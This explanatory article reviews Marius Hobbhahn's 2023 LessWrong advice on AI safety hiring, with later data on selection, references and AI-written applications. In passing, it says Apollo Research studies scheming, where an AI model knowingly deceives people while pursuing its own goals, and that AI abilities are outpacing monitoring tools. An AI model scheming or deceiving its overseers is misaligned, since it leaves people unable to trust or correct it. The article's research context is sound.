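# Marius Hobbhahn's advice on getting hired in AI safety

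## Hobbhahn's two roles and the job market he described

AI safety is technical and policy work to reduce serious risks from advanced AI. AI safety organisations include nonprofits, companies and teams inside the large AI developers. Most are young, and competition for their jobs is stiff. On 15 November 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, the head of one such organisation, Apollo Research, published a long post of advice for applicants on the forum LessWrong, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*. He wrote in a personal capacity and warned that much of the post came from experiences that might not apply to other people.

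The two sides in the title are the applicant's and the employer's. In the late summer of 2022, Hobbhahn was finishing a PhD in machine learning at Tübingen, in Germany, and applied for several full-time AI safety jobs. He reached the final stage of more than one process but received no offers. He was already involved in the field; an older copy of his CV lists a 2022 grant for independent safety research and a place in SERI MATS, a mentored AI safety research programme now called MATS. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo, which originally specialised in evaluations, or evals (tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do). By that November, he estimated, he had conducted 70 to 100 interviews that year. The post therefore draws on his own job search and, for the employer's side, mainly on one new organisation's hiring rounds.

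Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission), as Apollo Research (2026) announced in January. It now has a San Francisco office and focuses mainly on studying scheming, in which an AI model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Hobbhahn, still chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than researchers are improving the tools to monitor them, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

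### From CV to final interview

An application usually begins with CV screening, in which someone at the organisation makes a first cut based on the CV and some short written answers. Those who get through have a screening call, a first conversation about what they want to work on and what the organisation plans to do. Employers may also set a work test, a timed task that resembles the job. Some tests are long. Neel Nanda, who selects researchers to mentor through MATS, mentioned in a reply to Hobbhahn that the application includes a ten-hour task.

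Technical interviews come next, and Hobbhahn found that they differed a good deal between employers. Some asked general coding and mathematics questions, while others posed concrete problems from their own work, which gave him a better idea of what the staff did each day. Applicants for research scientist posts also have a research interview, where they discuss past projects and take questions. Hobbhahn's doctorate was unrelated to the safety research he wanted to do next, so he made sure to present his future plans as well. Some employers finish with a conversation with the prospective manager or someone more senior. For Hobbhahn, this was sometimes a friendly chat and sometimes a detailed examination on the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

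After the hiring process, the employer has a CV and three to ten hours of interviews to go on. Some processes run much longer. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side, describes one senior applicant who went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totaling eight hours, several leadership interviews and a work trial.

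### Too few researchers, too many applicants

When Hobbhahn began his own search, he expected to get a job without much trouble, because he was well into a machine learning doctorate, had read widely about AI safety, and people said the field was short of researchers. He later described this argument as arguably naive. Once he was hiring, he could see why it failed. There were far more good applicants than posts, so employers could insist on people who would contribute almost immediately. He noted that companies in other industries expect to spend the first couple of months training a new hire. AI safety organisations could skip that because MATS and similar programmes were already producing people who were useful from day one.

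The field did need people, but that need doesn't imply jobs. However large the problem, the number of researchers an organisation can employ depends on its money, its management and the hours its experienced staff can spend supervising newcomers. When those hours run out, the organisation turns away capable juniors who would have been useful after six months of guidance, and the work goes undone. Since people mostly become senior by doing the work under someone else, a shortage of experienced staff tends to perpetuate itself.

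In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a companion post from September 2023, Hobbhahn assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment. If the problem is about as hard as the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) or the Apollo space programme (400,000), the field would need to grow roughly a thousandfold. He labelled this part of the post fairly speculative, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison. But in the same post he argued that the field already had many more people it could use than positions for them.

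### "There should be more AI safety orgs"

Hobbhahn guessed that the available talent exceeded the available places by a factor of 2 to 20. The lower figure counts only people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and the higher one includes everyone who could do so within six months, given decent mentorship.

Hobbhahn had no solid method for this and said he would love for someone to do the estimate properly. He was going on several impressions:

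- the applications in Apollo's current hiring round, which was still open
- people whom MATS and training programmes such as MLAB had rejected although he thought they met the bar
- people whom Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and others had rejected although he thought somebody should clearly hire them
- MATS graduates who were struggling to find full-time work
- machine learning engineers who wanted to switch to safety and found no opening
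- conversations with others who were hiring

He gave no numbers for any of these because they would have revealed information he was not comfortable sharing. The pool may be smaller than these impressions suggest, since a person whom MATS, Redwood and Apollo all reject appears in three of them. Hobbhahn also admitted to bias, having just founded an organisation on the belief that there was a gap to fill. A tenfold range from someone with a stake in the answer is not a very useful estimate. The weaker claim, that more people could do the work than could get paid to do it, seems fairly safe. One commenter with years of machine learning experience, including leading a team, described a year and a half of independent alignment research and many rejections, and later added that the post had led to a good position. Another asked why some of the advertised salaries are so high if the pool is so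 large, which Hobbhahn's account does not explain.

Hobbhahn concluded that people should found more organisations, partly because he wanted the field to grow faster. He thought a handful of existing organisations could perhaps grow it tenfold every four years. But he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted tenfold growth every two years, which he thought probably required new organisations. He also thought little would be lost if more than half of the new organisations collapsed, because many of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI safety, and some might have gone to work on making AI more capable. He saw independent research on a grant as only a stopgap, because almost nobody with a family or an established job would take the risk.

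Hobbhahn responded to the objection that mentorship is the real bottleneck. He agreed that it was a huge one, but argued that all senior people started out junior and that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors because they had managed staff elsewhere or had good research intuitions. He said many capable mentors held comfortable jobs at big labs that gave them little reason to take on newcomers, and that new organisations would create places where people could learn to mentor.

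That may be right in the long run, but in the short run it helps only the people at the low end of his estimate, who need little supervision. Going from 2 to 20 means adding people who do need it, so while mentors are scarce, most of the larger pool can't be hired, however many organisations exist.

Funders had a similar difficulty. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on grants for technical safety research, replied that the foundation wanted to spend more on AI safety but did not have enough staff to assess proposals. It also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to change career.

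### Who is scarce in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) is a more recent review of posts and documents on hiring, which its author gathered in late April 2026 from roughly the previous three years. Many of the research fellowships through which people now enter the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, the author expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, at least four times Hobbhahn's 2023 figure for everyone working full-time on alignment. The review's weaknesses are that the acceptance rates come from the author's own unpublished research, the author had been in the field for four months, and much of the material comes from a few prolific sources, especially MATS.

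Graduates of MATS, the best-known programme, seem to find work. In 2023 Hobbhahn wanted at least half of MATS scholars to get jobs immediately afterwards, and thought the field was far from achieving this. MATS now reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. But entering the field at some point is easier than finding a job straight away, and the review's author suspects that MATS, which is prestigious, places its people better than most programmes do.

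The crowding is worst among junior technical researchers. They need supervision, and interviews that MATS Research held with employers and funders in late 2025 trace very selective hiring to the shortage of people who can give it. Elsewhere the gaps vary by role, as the review describes them:

| Kind of work | Supply of people | What employers struggle to find |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Thousands of mostly junior fellows a year | Senior researchers who can work alone and mentor others; research managers |
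| AI security | Very few training programmes | Information security specialists, a skill that nearly half of AI-lab listings on one large job board required |
| Policy and governance | Some 15 to 20 fellowships, most with plenty of applicants | People with both technical and policy knowledge; experienced political operators |
| Operations and fieldbuilding (running organisations, and bringing people into the field) | Often hundreds of applicants per opening | Heads of operations and chiefs of staff; generalists who know the field well |
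| Grantmaking | Only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, many hired young | People with judgement about projects and a commitment to the mission |

The policy row is the least certain, because governance organisations publish almost nothing about their hiring needs.

Operations hiring is the most puzzling case. One organisation in *New talent is coming to AI safety* received 670 applications for a single special projects position, yet interviewees also described posts that stayed empty for months. A lack of talent may be part of the explanation, since one employer found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. But it can't be the whole explanation if posts stay empty when 20 people look ready. Another employer routinely saw at least that many candidates per round who looked ready to advance, and some applicants described organisations that openly preferred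 leaving a post vacant to risking a wrong hire. Most of the applicants interviewed came forward after an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably leans towards frustrated people.

Employers now offer high salaries for the people they can't find. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, had 35 staff in mid-2026 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money to expand but was limited by the supply of people. Anthropic (2026), the AI developer, opened a residency at $350,000 to $500,000 a year for professors, technical founders and senior engineers from other fields, with no machine learning background required. This partly answers the commenter who wondered about salaries, since much of that money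 is for experience that most candidates don't have. Apollo Research had more good candidates than it could hire in 2023, but in a 2026 hiring post it named "having more hands on deck" as the main thing its monitoring work lacked, and asked for no formal background in AI safety.

Hobbhahn's account of 2023 therefore fits best for early-career people competing for research jobs, where he gained most of his experience. His advice to them starts from the claim that hiring is somewhat random but mostly depends on fit, meaning how well a person's skills, interests and way of working match the particular job. So he advised them to get good at the work itself and finish projects that let an outsider judge their skill. He also told them to apply to several places, sooner than feels comfortable and with a plan in case every application fails, because even strong candidates should expect more rejections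 than offers. He urged them to be honest about their abilities and to avoid jobs whose daily work they don't care about.

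## Does hiring pick the right people?

Hobbhahn thought that hiring in AI safety mostly picks the right people. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, he called the system "mostly meritocratic", meaning that the people who get offers tend to be the best fits, though luck and connections play some part. He had expected luck to matter much more.

Some of his reasons come from his own job search in 2022. Whenever he felt that an interview had gone badly, he was soon rejected, which suggested that the interviewers had noticed the same weaknesses. He also often knew the person who got the job, because the field is small. Before he found out who it was, he tended to assume that the employer had made a mistake or hired someone well connected, but he came to believe that every job he had narrowly missed had gone to someone who was clearly a better fit.

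His other reasons come from interviewing. He found expertise much harder to fake than he had expected. A good question quickly reveals the limit of what someone knows, and he doubted that anyone could pass for a good machine learning engineer for 60 minutes without being one. He thought bad days mattered little compared with differences in skill between candidates. Most applicants were also honest about what they couldn't do, so he could often just ask.

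### Good hires and missed candidates

An employer can hire good people and still reject many others who are just as capable. Suppose 100 people apply for one job and 20 of them could do it well. A perfect process hires one of the 20 and rejects 99 people, of whom 19, or about 19%, are capable. If the employer chose at random, about 20% of the rejected applicants would be capable. The quality of the process therefore greatly affects who gets the job but barely changes the share of rejected applicants who could have done it well.

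Hobbhahn's evidence is nearly all about the people who got hired. If expertise is hard to fake and most applicants are honest, few bad candidates will be hired, but a good one can still freeze in an interview or never get one. His comparisons of himself with the successful candidates favored them, and they carry some weight because he had reason to want the opposite. But he made them after learning the result, when it is easy to see why the winner deserved the job, and they only cover people who reached the last stages. His rejections after weak interviews show that employers acted on what they saw, but not that interviews predict how well people work.

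An employer can watch a new hire at work but rarely finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. So someone who has run a hundred interviews may have good feedback about bad hires but almost none about good candidates they rejected.

Hobbhahn generally didn't claim that rejected applicants were weak, though he made an exception for those who never got an interview. He wrote that even someone among the top five candidates for a post should expect a rejection, and in a companion post he counted people rejected by leading labs among the field's unused talent. He is a reasonable example himself, having co-founded Apollo within a year of his own rejections.

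### Neel Nanda on CV screening

The original post told these applicants that their rejection basically meant "You clearly aren't there yet", and that they should spend six months or so building skills before trying again. Nanda, who had screened a lot of CVs, replied that this felt false to him. He called CV screening "a super noisy process" in which it is easy to give credentials too much weight and to favour people whose abilities happen to show up on paper. The result also depends on how well someone writes a CV, such as whether the relevant jobs, publications and projects are easy to spot. Six months of study may make a person better at the work without producing anything a screener can see.

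Nanda compared this with the ten-hour task in his own MATS application. He said the difference between what he learned from the task and from the CV was "like night and day". He accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper, while others who looked good did badly. In response, Hobbhahn changed the wording to "You might not be there yet" and added a note that CV screening can be noisy, but he kept his general verdict on hiring. Nanda has since relied on the task even more. In 2025 it took about 20 hours, according to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, in which he welcomed applicants of any background and put promise ahead of credentials.

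Both of them could be right. Suppose the employer picks ten of the same 100 applicants at random, but then interviews so well that it always recognises a capable person. There is about a 90% chance that at least one of the ten is capable, so the employer will usually make a good hire. But on average the screen has removed 18 of the 20 capable applicants, and the best applicant had only a one in ten chance of an interview. Very noisy screening is compatible with good hires, but not with Hobbhahn's stronger statement that the people with the best fit get the job, unless that means the best of those interviewed.

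Real screening is better than random selection, but it can be very quick. *How to become a better applicant in one week*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a recent hiring round with just under 800 applicants. The writer, who has worked on seven hiring rounds, split the applications with a colleague and had a week to read 400 CVs and 1,200 short answers alongside other work, which left less than five minutes per applicant. They could grade only a few dozen work tests, so they cut more than 90% of the applicants before that stage.

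The writer needed a strong reason to say yes to an applicant, but "any reason to say no" was enough for a rejection. Most rejected applications had no real mistakes but didn't stand out, and the writer admits to missing some good candidates. A referral from someone the staff knew was one of the most common reasons for a yes. The article doesn't name the role, and the writer's own jobs have been in writing, so the account may not apply to research jobs, where screeners can also look at code and papers. A follow-up, *High impact roles hire differently*, describes unusual standards and tests among employers in this area, which have thrown off promising applicants even after they passed the CV stage.

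### What MATS found in its own data

MATS has some of the few figures on how well applications predict later work, though they are for fellowship places, not jobs. MATS (2026), an unsigned working analysis from May, covers five cohorts and describes selection from applications as "fundamentally noisy".

For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS used AI models to screen applicants and to score their materials for research skills, technical ability and soft skills. Mentors then reviewed the remaining applicants and ranked those they wanted. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the mentors and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

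One way to test such a process is to compare what MATS knew about people when they applied with how mentors rated them during the fellowship. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* makes this comparison for three earlier cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. Information such as education, coding-test results and, in later cohorts, reviewers' scores accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. These samples are small and include only people MATS admitted. Because the fellows had all passed the same selection, they differed less from each other than the applicants did, so the same information might have predicted more in the whole pool.

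MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined a general programming test sold by CodeSignal. In random pairs of one admitted and one unsuccessful applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, the score had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Selection may explain part of this, since people admitted despite low scores probably had other strengths. Still, the pattern held in three cohorts, and the analysis recommended that MATS give the test less weight or drop it.

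MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* includes data that bear directly on Nanda's objection. Fourteen of his trainees had failed the central screen of written materials, but mentors later ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. The two processes therefore pick different people, but the data can't show which chooses better, since the group is tiny and Nanda was largely judging people he had trained. The same analysis found practically no relation between the central score and results on a take-home test designed by Anthropic among the 87 people who took it, although all of them had already got through most of the selection.

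### Experienced people from other fields

CV screening is probably least reliable for people whose careers look unfamiliar. In the 2026 interviews with experienced career changers and people on the hiring side, three organisations said they had trouble reading credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates said they didn't know what employers were looking for. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events an applicant had attended or whether the applicant knew the vocabulary. Someone who matched candidates to jobs had been asked to screen for "taste" and "judgment" without a definition of either. A reader with over 20 years in public health replied that several people had called former government staff too rigid for AI work. That description fits public health poorly, because the job involves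 responding to new outbreaks.

The interviews mostly concern operations, policy, communications and management, where an organisation founded by researchers may have little experience of judging candidates. In eight accounts, interviewers were still learning to assess these skills, and some relied heavily on AI-generated questions. One employer used a work test that covered different skills from those in the job description.

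In the same interviews, there is also a case where a work trial corrected a misleading first impression. At the organisation where people with impressive operations CVs did badly in work trials, a candidate with a less obvious background did very well by setting sensible priorities, being thorough and showing independent judgement. Other candidates with CVs like theirs may not have reached the trial.

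Even sympathetic reviewers make this kind of mistake. Jacob is an organiser of Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety. After reading more than 700 applications, he wrote that the team had surely rejected a handful of people because it misread how they presented themselves.

### Research on interviews and work tests

Psychologists who study hiring usually measure a method by its validity, which is the correlation between people's scores on it and their later job performance. Zero means the scores are useless and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. For a long time the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the evidence and concluded that the usual methods remain useful but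 predict performance considerably less well than people had thought. The table gives some of their estimates, as restated in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column converts each revised figure into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants would do the job better. It assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

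| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same job-related questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

These figures support Hobbhahn's view that a well-run interview is informative, since structured interviews rank highest. They also suggest that interviewers should be less confident than he was. A single structured interview picks the better of two people less than two thirds of the time, and results vary widely, with most correlations between 0.18 and 0.66. Sackett and colleagues estimate that combining six common measures gives a correlation of 0.61, which would raise the chance of picking the better person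 to about 71%.

The review also gives some support to Nanda's preference for work tests. It has no figure for CV screening, but years of experience, which are easy to read off a CV, predict almost nothing. Measures tied to the specific job generally predict better than measures of general ability or personality. Still, the average work sample falls far short of the huge improvement he described. His task may be better than average, because 10 or 20 hours of research is a much longer sample than most employers ask for.

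Researchers disagree about how low the true figures are. About 80% of the studies test people who already have the job. The weakest applicants were never hired, so the remaining people are more alike, which makes any test look less predictive than it would be among applicants. Earlier reviews corrected for this by raising the correlations. Sackett and colleagues argue that the reviews raised them too far, because they took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of employees. Most of those employees were hired by another method only loosely related to the test, so the correction for them should be small.

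In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023), Oh, Mendoza and Le reply that dropping the correction for all such studies is too sweeping. They cite older reviews in which studies of applicants and employees gave about the same results, and they note that the narrowing is stronger for ability tests than for personality tests. If they are right, the true correlations are higher. But even at Schmidt and Hunter's original 0.51 for structured interviews, the higher-scoring of two applicants would be the better worker only about 67% of the time, so the dispute makes little difference to an applicant wondering whether a rejection was a mistake. The research covers a very wide range of jobs, and none of it is about AI safety jobs in particular.

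### Honesty when AI can write the application

Hobbhahn's confidence in hiring depends partly on applicants telling the truth, and he urged them to do so. He argued that interviews could be short if everyone described their skills accurately. Because some people lie, employers have to check applicants' claims in depth, and they add more checks as applicants find new ways to cheat. This makes the process longer for honest applicants.

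This is a good reason to want everyone to be honest, but it gives an individual applicant little reason to be, since one more lie adds little harm. So he also appealed to self-interest. Interviewers may have done hundreds of interviews and an applicant only a few, so the interviewer will usually notice a lie. Employers treat dishonesty as a serious warning sign, and anyone who gets away with it will struggle once the work starts. He thought this applied to a lesser extent to "soft lies", such as exaggerating a skill or leaving out an important qualification.

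Hobbhahn also advised people to commit to honesty before the process begins. It is easier to decide in advance, since someone who badly wants a job or panics halfway through can easily justify cheating "just a bit". They might ask a friend who has been through the interviews for hints, or overstate a skill that nobody seems likely to check. He also told applicants not to understate their abilities.

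The weak point is the assumption that interviewers catch most liars, since they only know about the ones they caught. In 2026, much of the risk also comes before anyone has spoken to the applicant, because AI can write a CV to match any job description. Recruiters in the 2026 interviews described CVs that fitted the advertised role too closely to be real, and one had called applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their own CVs. This supports Hobbhahn's claim that expertise is hard to fake in conversation, but each of those calls could have gone to an honest person whose CV matched the advert less closely.

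Economists have measured a similar effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for one-off jobs. Before AI writing tools, tailoring a letter to the job took effort, so employers could treat it as a sign of a good worker. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the site introduced an AI letter-writer in 2023, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may favour established people over newcomers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) modelled what would happen to coding jobs on the site if written applications carried no information. In the model, the most able fifth of workers would get hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. AI safety organisations usually also use interviews and work tests, so their final choices should suffer less, though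 screening would suffer in the same way.

Human readers may also handle AI-written text badly. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) report a randomised trial with 697 applicants to a teaching fellowship in Ghana, about 60% of whom had used AI-generated text in their essays. Screeners at first gave these essays much higher marks, then became suspicious and marked them down, although the rules didn't require it. When GPT-4 alone graded the essays, the share of applicants who were eventually hired rose by 11 percentage points, or 73%. The later assessors didn't know who had graded the essays, so the human screeners had probably been turning away people who would have done well in person. This doesn't show whether those people went on to teach well.

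MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer from 37% of 2,104 applicants. On the question that most people answered, mentors ranked 5% of applicants whose text was flagged and 10% of those whose text looked human. Such tools make mistakes, particularly with non-native English speakers who use AI to polish their writing. The AI-written answers may also simply have been worse. Jacob found that AI-written applications to Lateral consistently did badly because they all sounded and reasoned alike, so a strong applicant who used AI risked looking average.

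Take-home tests, the main remedy for noisy CVs, have the same problem. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants took a written exercise on judging a research idea, and MATS marked 24 of them for cheating by misusing AI. On average, those 24 scored as well as the top group of honest applicants. Mentors passed over most of them but still ranked three, and the 24 don't include anyone who cheated without getting caught. Applicants who want to commit to honesty in advance now also have to check each employer's rules. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids using AI to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it, while Lateral discouraged it but didn't ban it.

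## Work that shows an employer what you can do

Hobbhahn's main advice in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* was to "focus on getting good" at the core work of a particular job. He believed that hiring mostly rewards skill, and he saw little point in trying to outwit interviewers. Applicants can usually find out what the core work is from the job description, he wrote, and most employers will tell anyone who asks.

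Hobbhahn knew how obvious this sounded, but he thought people often put their effort elsewhere. Some spend every spare hour on LeetCode, a website of generic coding exercises like those in technology companies' interviews. Others build up contacts until somebody gives them a job they aren't qualified to do, or join many projects without contributing much, to get their names seen. He granted that coding practice and contacts help, but objected that whoever gets a job this way still has to do it, and colleagues soon notice when someone can't.

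Joining too many projects can also look bad to employers. Nathan Lambert, who recruits for language-model research at the nonprofit Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* that he slightly marks down junior researchers who are middle authors on too many papers. He would rather see them go deep into one thing first.

### Applicants A and B

Hobbhahn also told applicants to provide legible evidence, meaning finished work, such as public code or a report, that lets an outsider judge their skill. Without it, an employer may not be able to tell how good someone is. An engineer may have spent years on private company code, while someone who did very little can be listed as a contributor to a well-known public project.

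He imagined two people applying for a job in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Both have a decent background in machine learning and care about the organisation's mission. Applicant A has interesting ideas for projects. Applicant B also has good ideas, and has spent three months on an interpretability project, made the code public and written a report.

The employer can read B's work to see how well B does research, whereas A can only talk about doing research. B applied after three months of this work, so B probably enjoys it. Finishing the project and writing it up took some persistence, which is hard to judge in an interview. B also has less to learn before becoming useful, which matters to employers who don't want to train people. A may be just as strong in every respect, but the employer would have to guess. Hobbhahn noted that three months is very little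 compared with the roughly five years of education they share, yet it makes a huge difference to the employer.

The example assumes that B's project is good. Public code also lets an employer see weaknesses that A can keep hidden, and not everyone can afford three months of unpaid work.

B also learns whether the work is a good fit. Several times, Hobbhahn had been convinced that he should work in some area of AI safety, then started a project and found that he didn't enjoy it or wasn't good enough at it. A person loses less by discovering this in a project than in a job. He therefore advised people to start on whatever sounds interesting, without asking permission or reading everything first.

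He thought doing a project alone was possible but much harder than working with a mentor or collaborators. He strongly recommended MATS, ARENA (a technical training programme), AI Safety Camp and similar schemes, and said he had gained a lot from MATS even though he had already done independent research. MATS says it selects only about 4–7% of applicants, so many people will have to start without it. Hobbhahn's advice was to "focus on getting good", but in an opt-in survey of 123 MATS alumni, described in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, respondents most often credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV, not with improving their skills directly.

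Public work can also bring employers to the applicant. Several people and organisations had asked Hobbhahn to apply for a job or help with a project, and almost all of them mentioned one of his blog posts. Lambert first noticed two recent Ai2 hires in a similar way. One had a reputation from blogging, and the other sent a cold email with good posts on subjects Lambert was working on, and had also contributed to open-source projects. These are success stories, so they leave out people whose posts got no response. But employers seem willing to accept projects in place of a long career. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers wanted a strong track record, from either years of experience or "a few impressive projects". BlueDot runs AI safety courses and recommends its own as the first step.

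Some evidence also suggests that people who have finished work before will do so again. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers two cohorts in which reviewers had scored applicants' publication records. That score was the strongest single predictor of whether a fellow published after the programme. A model using all the application data ranked a random fellow who published above a random one who didn't 75% to 78% of the time. But the cohorts had only 21 and 87 fellows, and MATS built and tested the model on the same fellows, which makes a model look more accurate than it is.

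### How Apollo hires

Apollo's own hiring closely follows Hobbhahn's advice. According to Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo*, applicants submit a CV and answer a short set of questions, then have a 30-minute call. Next, they do a take-home task of 2 to 2.5 hours that is closely tied to the job. They then have role-specific interviews, typically three of an hour each and also about actual work, and finally an hour with the leadership. An applicant who completes every stage spends about seven hours on the process, at least five of them on the kind of work Apollo does.

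Apollo looks for a "proven record of authorship that speaks louder than credentials", such as code the applicant has shipped or a programme built from scratch. In its autumn 2025 job advert, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, it ruled out LeetCode-style interviews and suggested that applicants prepare by building their own evals. It welcomed self-taught people and counted independent research as experience. Applicants could send links to their work, and a cover letter was optional.

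This is only one employer's practice, and it doesn't independently confirm Hobbhahn's advice, because he runs Apollo. The kind of project also matters. Apollo asks researchers for direct experience relevant to scheming, deception or closely related subjects. It wants engineers who have built production-grade systems, and a three-month research project may not show that they have. Applicant B would have had a particular problem in 2025, when Apollo said in its advert that it wasn't hiring for interpretability.

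Other employers do test general coding. METR may use a code screen, take-home tests and an in-person work trial, and MATS advises people to practise coding challenges if their research area requires a coding test. Applicants to such places need at least some practice. But a high score may not show much beyond the ability to pass the test. MATS found that, among people it admitted, scores on the general programming test had almost no relation even to mentors' ratings of how well they carried out research, with correlations of −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 in three cohorts.

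### References from people who have seen the work

Employers seem to trust some references more than any public project. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the dominant signal was having worked with the applicant or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, which it called "far richer evidence than credentials, interviews, or even publications". MATS attributed this to the shortage of supervisors, which makes a bad hire too damaging. Ordinary academic references were of little use because professors call all their students brilliant.

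One person conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It doesn't include a count of how many interviewees put references first, and few of the interviews were about governance jobs. MATS also has an interest in the result. It offers three months of work with a well-known mentor, which is very valuable if references from such mentors decide who gets hired, and the report ends with an appeal for donations. Still, MATS included a less flattering complaint, that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

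This is compatible with Hobbhahn's advice, even though he thought a social network "helps a bit". He was warning against contacts as a substitute for skill, and a reference from a supervisor is evidence of skill. It may well be better evidence than public code, because the supervisor saw how much help the applicant needed and what happened when an experiment failed. The applicant also had to do good work to earn it. An endorsement from a friend who has never worked with the applicant doesn't provide this evidence, and MATS doesn't clearly separate the two.

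MATS's selection data give some idea of how much references add. Among summer 2026 applicants, mentors ranked 19.6% of those with a referee from an AI safety organisation as people they wanted, compared with 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. But people with such referees have usually worked in the field already, so their applications were probably stronger in other ways too. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at how fellows in an earlier cohort did. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, knowing about the referee did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores.

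This is consistent with references mostly repeating what reviewers can see in the rest of the application. However, the analysis considered only where the referee worked, while MATS's interviewees were talking about what referees write.

Besides helping people prove their skill, a network helps them hear about jobs. The Field Building Blog guessed that 30–50% of paid roles in the field are filled outside open hiring rounds, for instance when a manager asks around for names or a volunteer moves into a paid post. One commenter put the figure at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Nobody has counted, but if these guesses are roughly right, Hobbhahn's advice undervalues contacts, especially for experienced people.

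In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Conor Barnes (2025) summarised an 80,000 Hours survey of leaders of AI safety organisations. Respondents strongly urged applicants to publish projects, blog posts, comments and videos, because employers need to know that a person can do the work and is "proactive, energetic, and reasonable". They also advised going to events to meet people, particularly in Washington DC. Barnes doesn't report how many gave each answer, so the survey can't show whether public work or meeting people matters more. The survey also asked what applicants should do, which may differ from how employers hire, since they may recommend public work to strangers but hire people they know.

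Public work is probably the best place to start for someone without contacts. MATS tells applicants to publish their findings partly to "cultivate strong references", and Hobbhahn's posts brought him contacts too.

### What code proves when AI can write it

When Hobbhahn wrote in 2023, a large public project was fairly good evidence that somebody had spent months writing code. An AI agent can now write much of that code. An employer can no longer take B's tidy code as proof that B can program, or the finished project as proof of persistence, since the project may have taken only a week. B has still chosen the subject and probably knows more about it than A. B's report may now be more useful than the code, if it explains why B picked the question and how B ruled out other explanations for the results. AI can help write that too, but an interviewer can ask B about it.

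Cui and colleagues found that tailoring cover letters on Freelancer.com lost value even for letters written without the site's AI tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. If the same happens with public code, people who write every line themselves will also lose out. But workers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer than usual editing an AI draft. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time went with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. This may be partly because people edit more carefully when a job suits them.

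Take-home tests are also becoming less useful for judging applicants, as Tristan Hume, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI models run faster, describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. More than 1,000 applicants had taken his test, which asked them to speed up a program on a simulated chip and allowed them to use AI. It had worked especially well for people with little on their CVs, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost every applicant within the four-hour limit. Hume made the problem harder and cut the time to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result.

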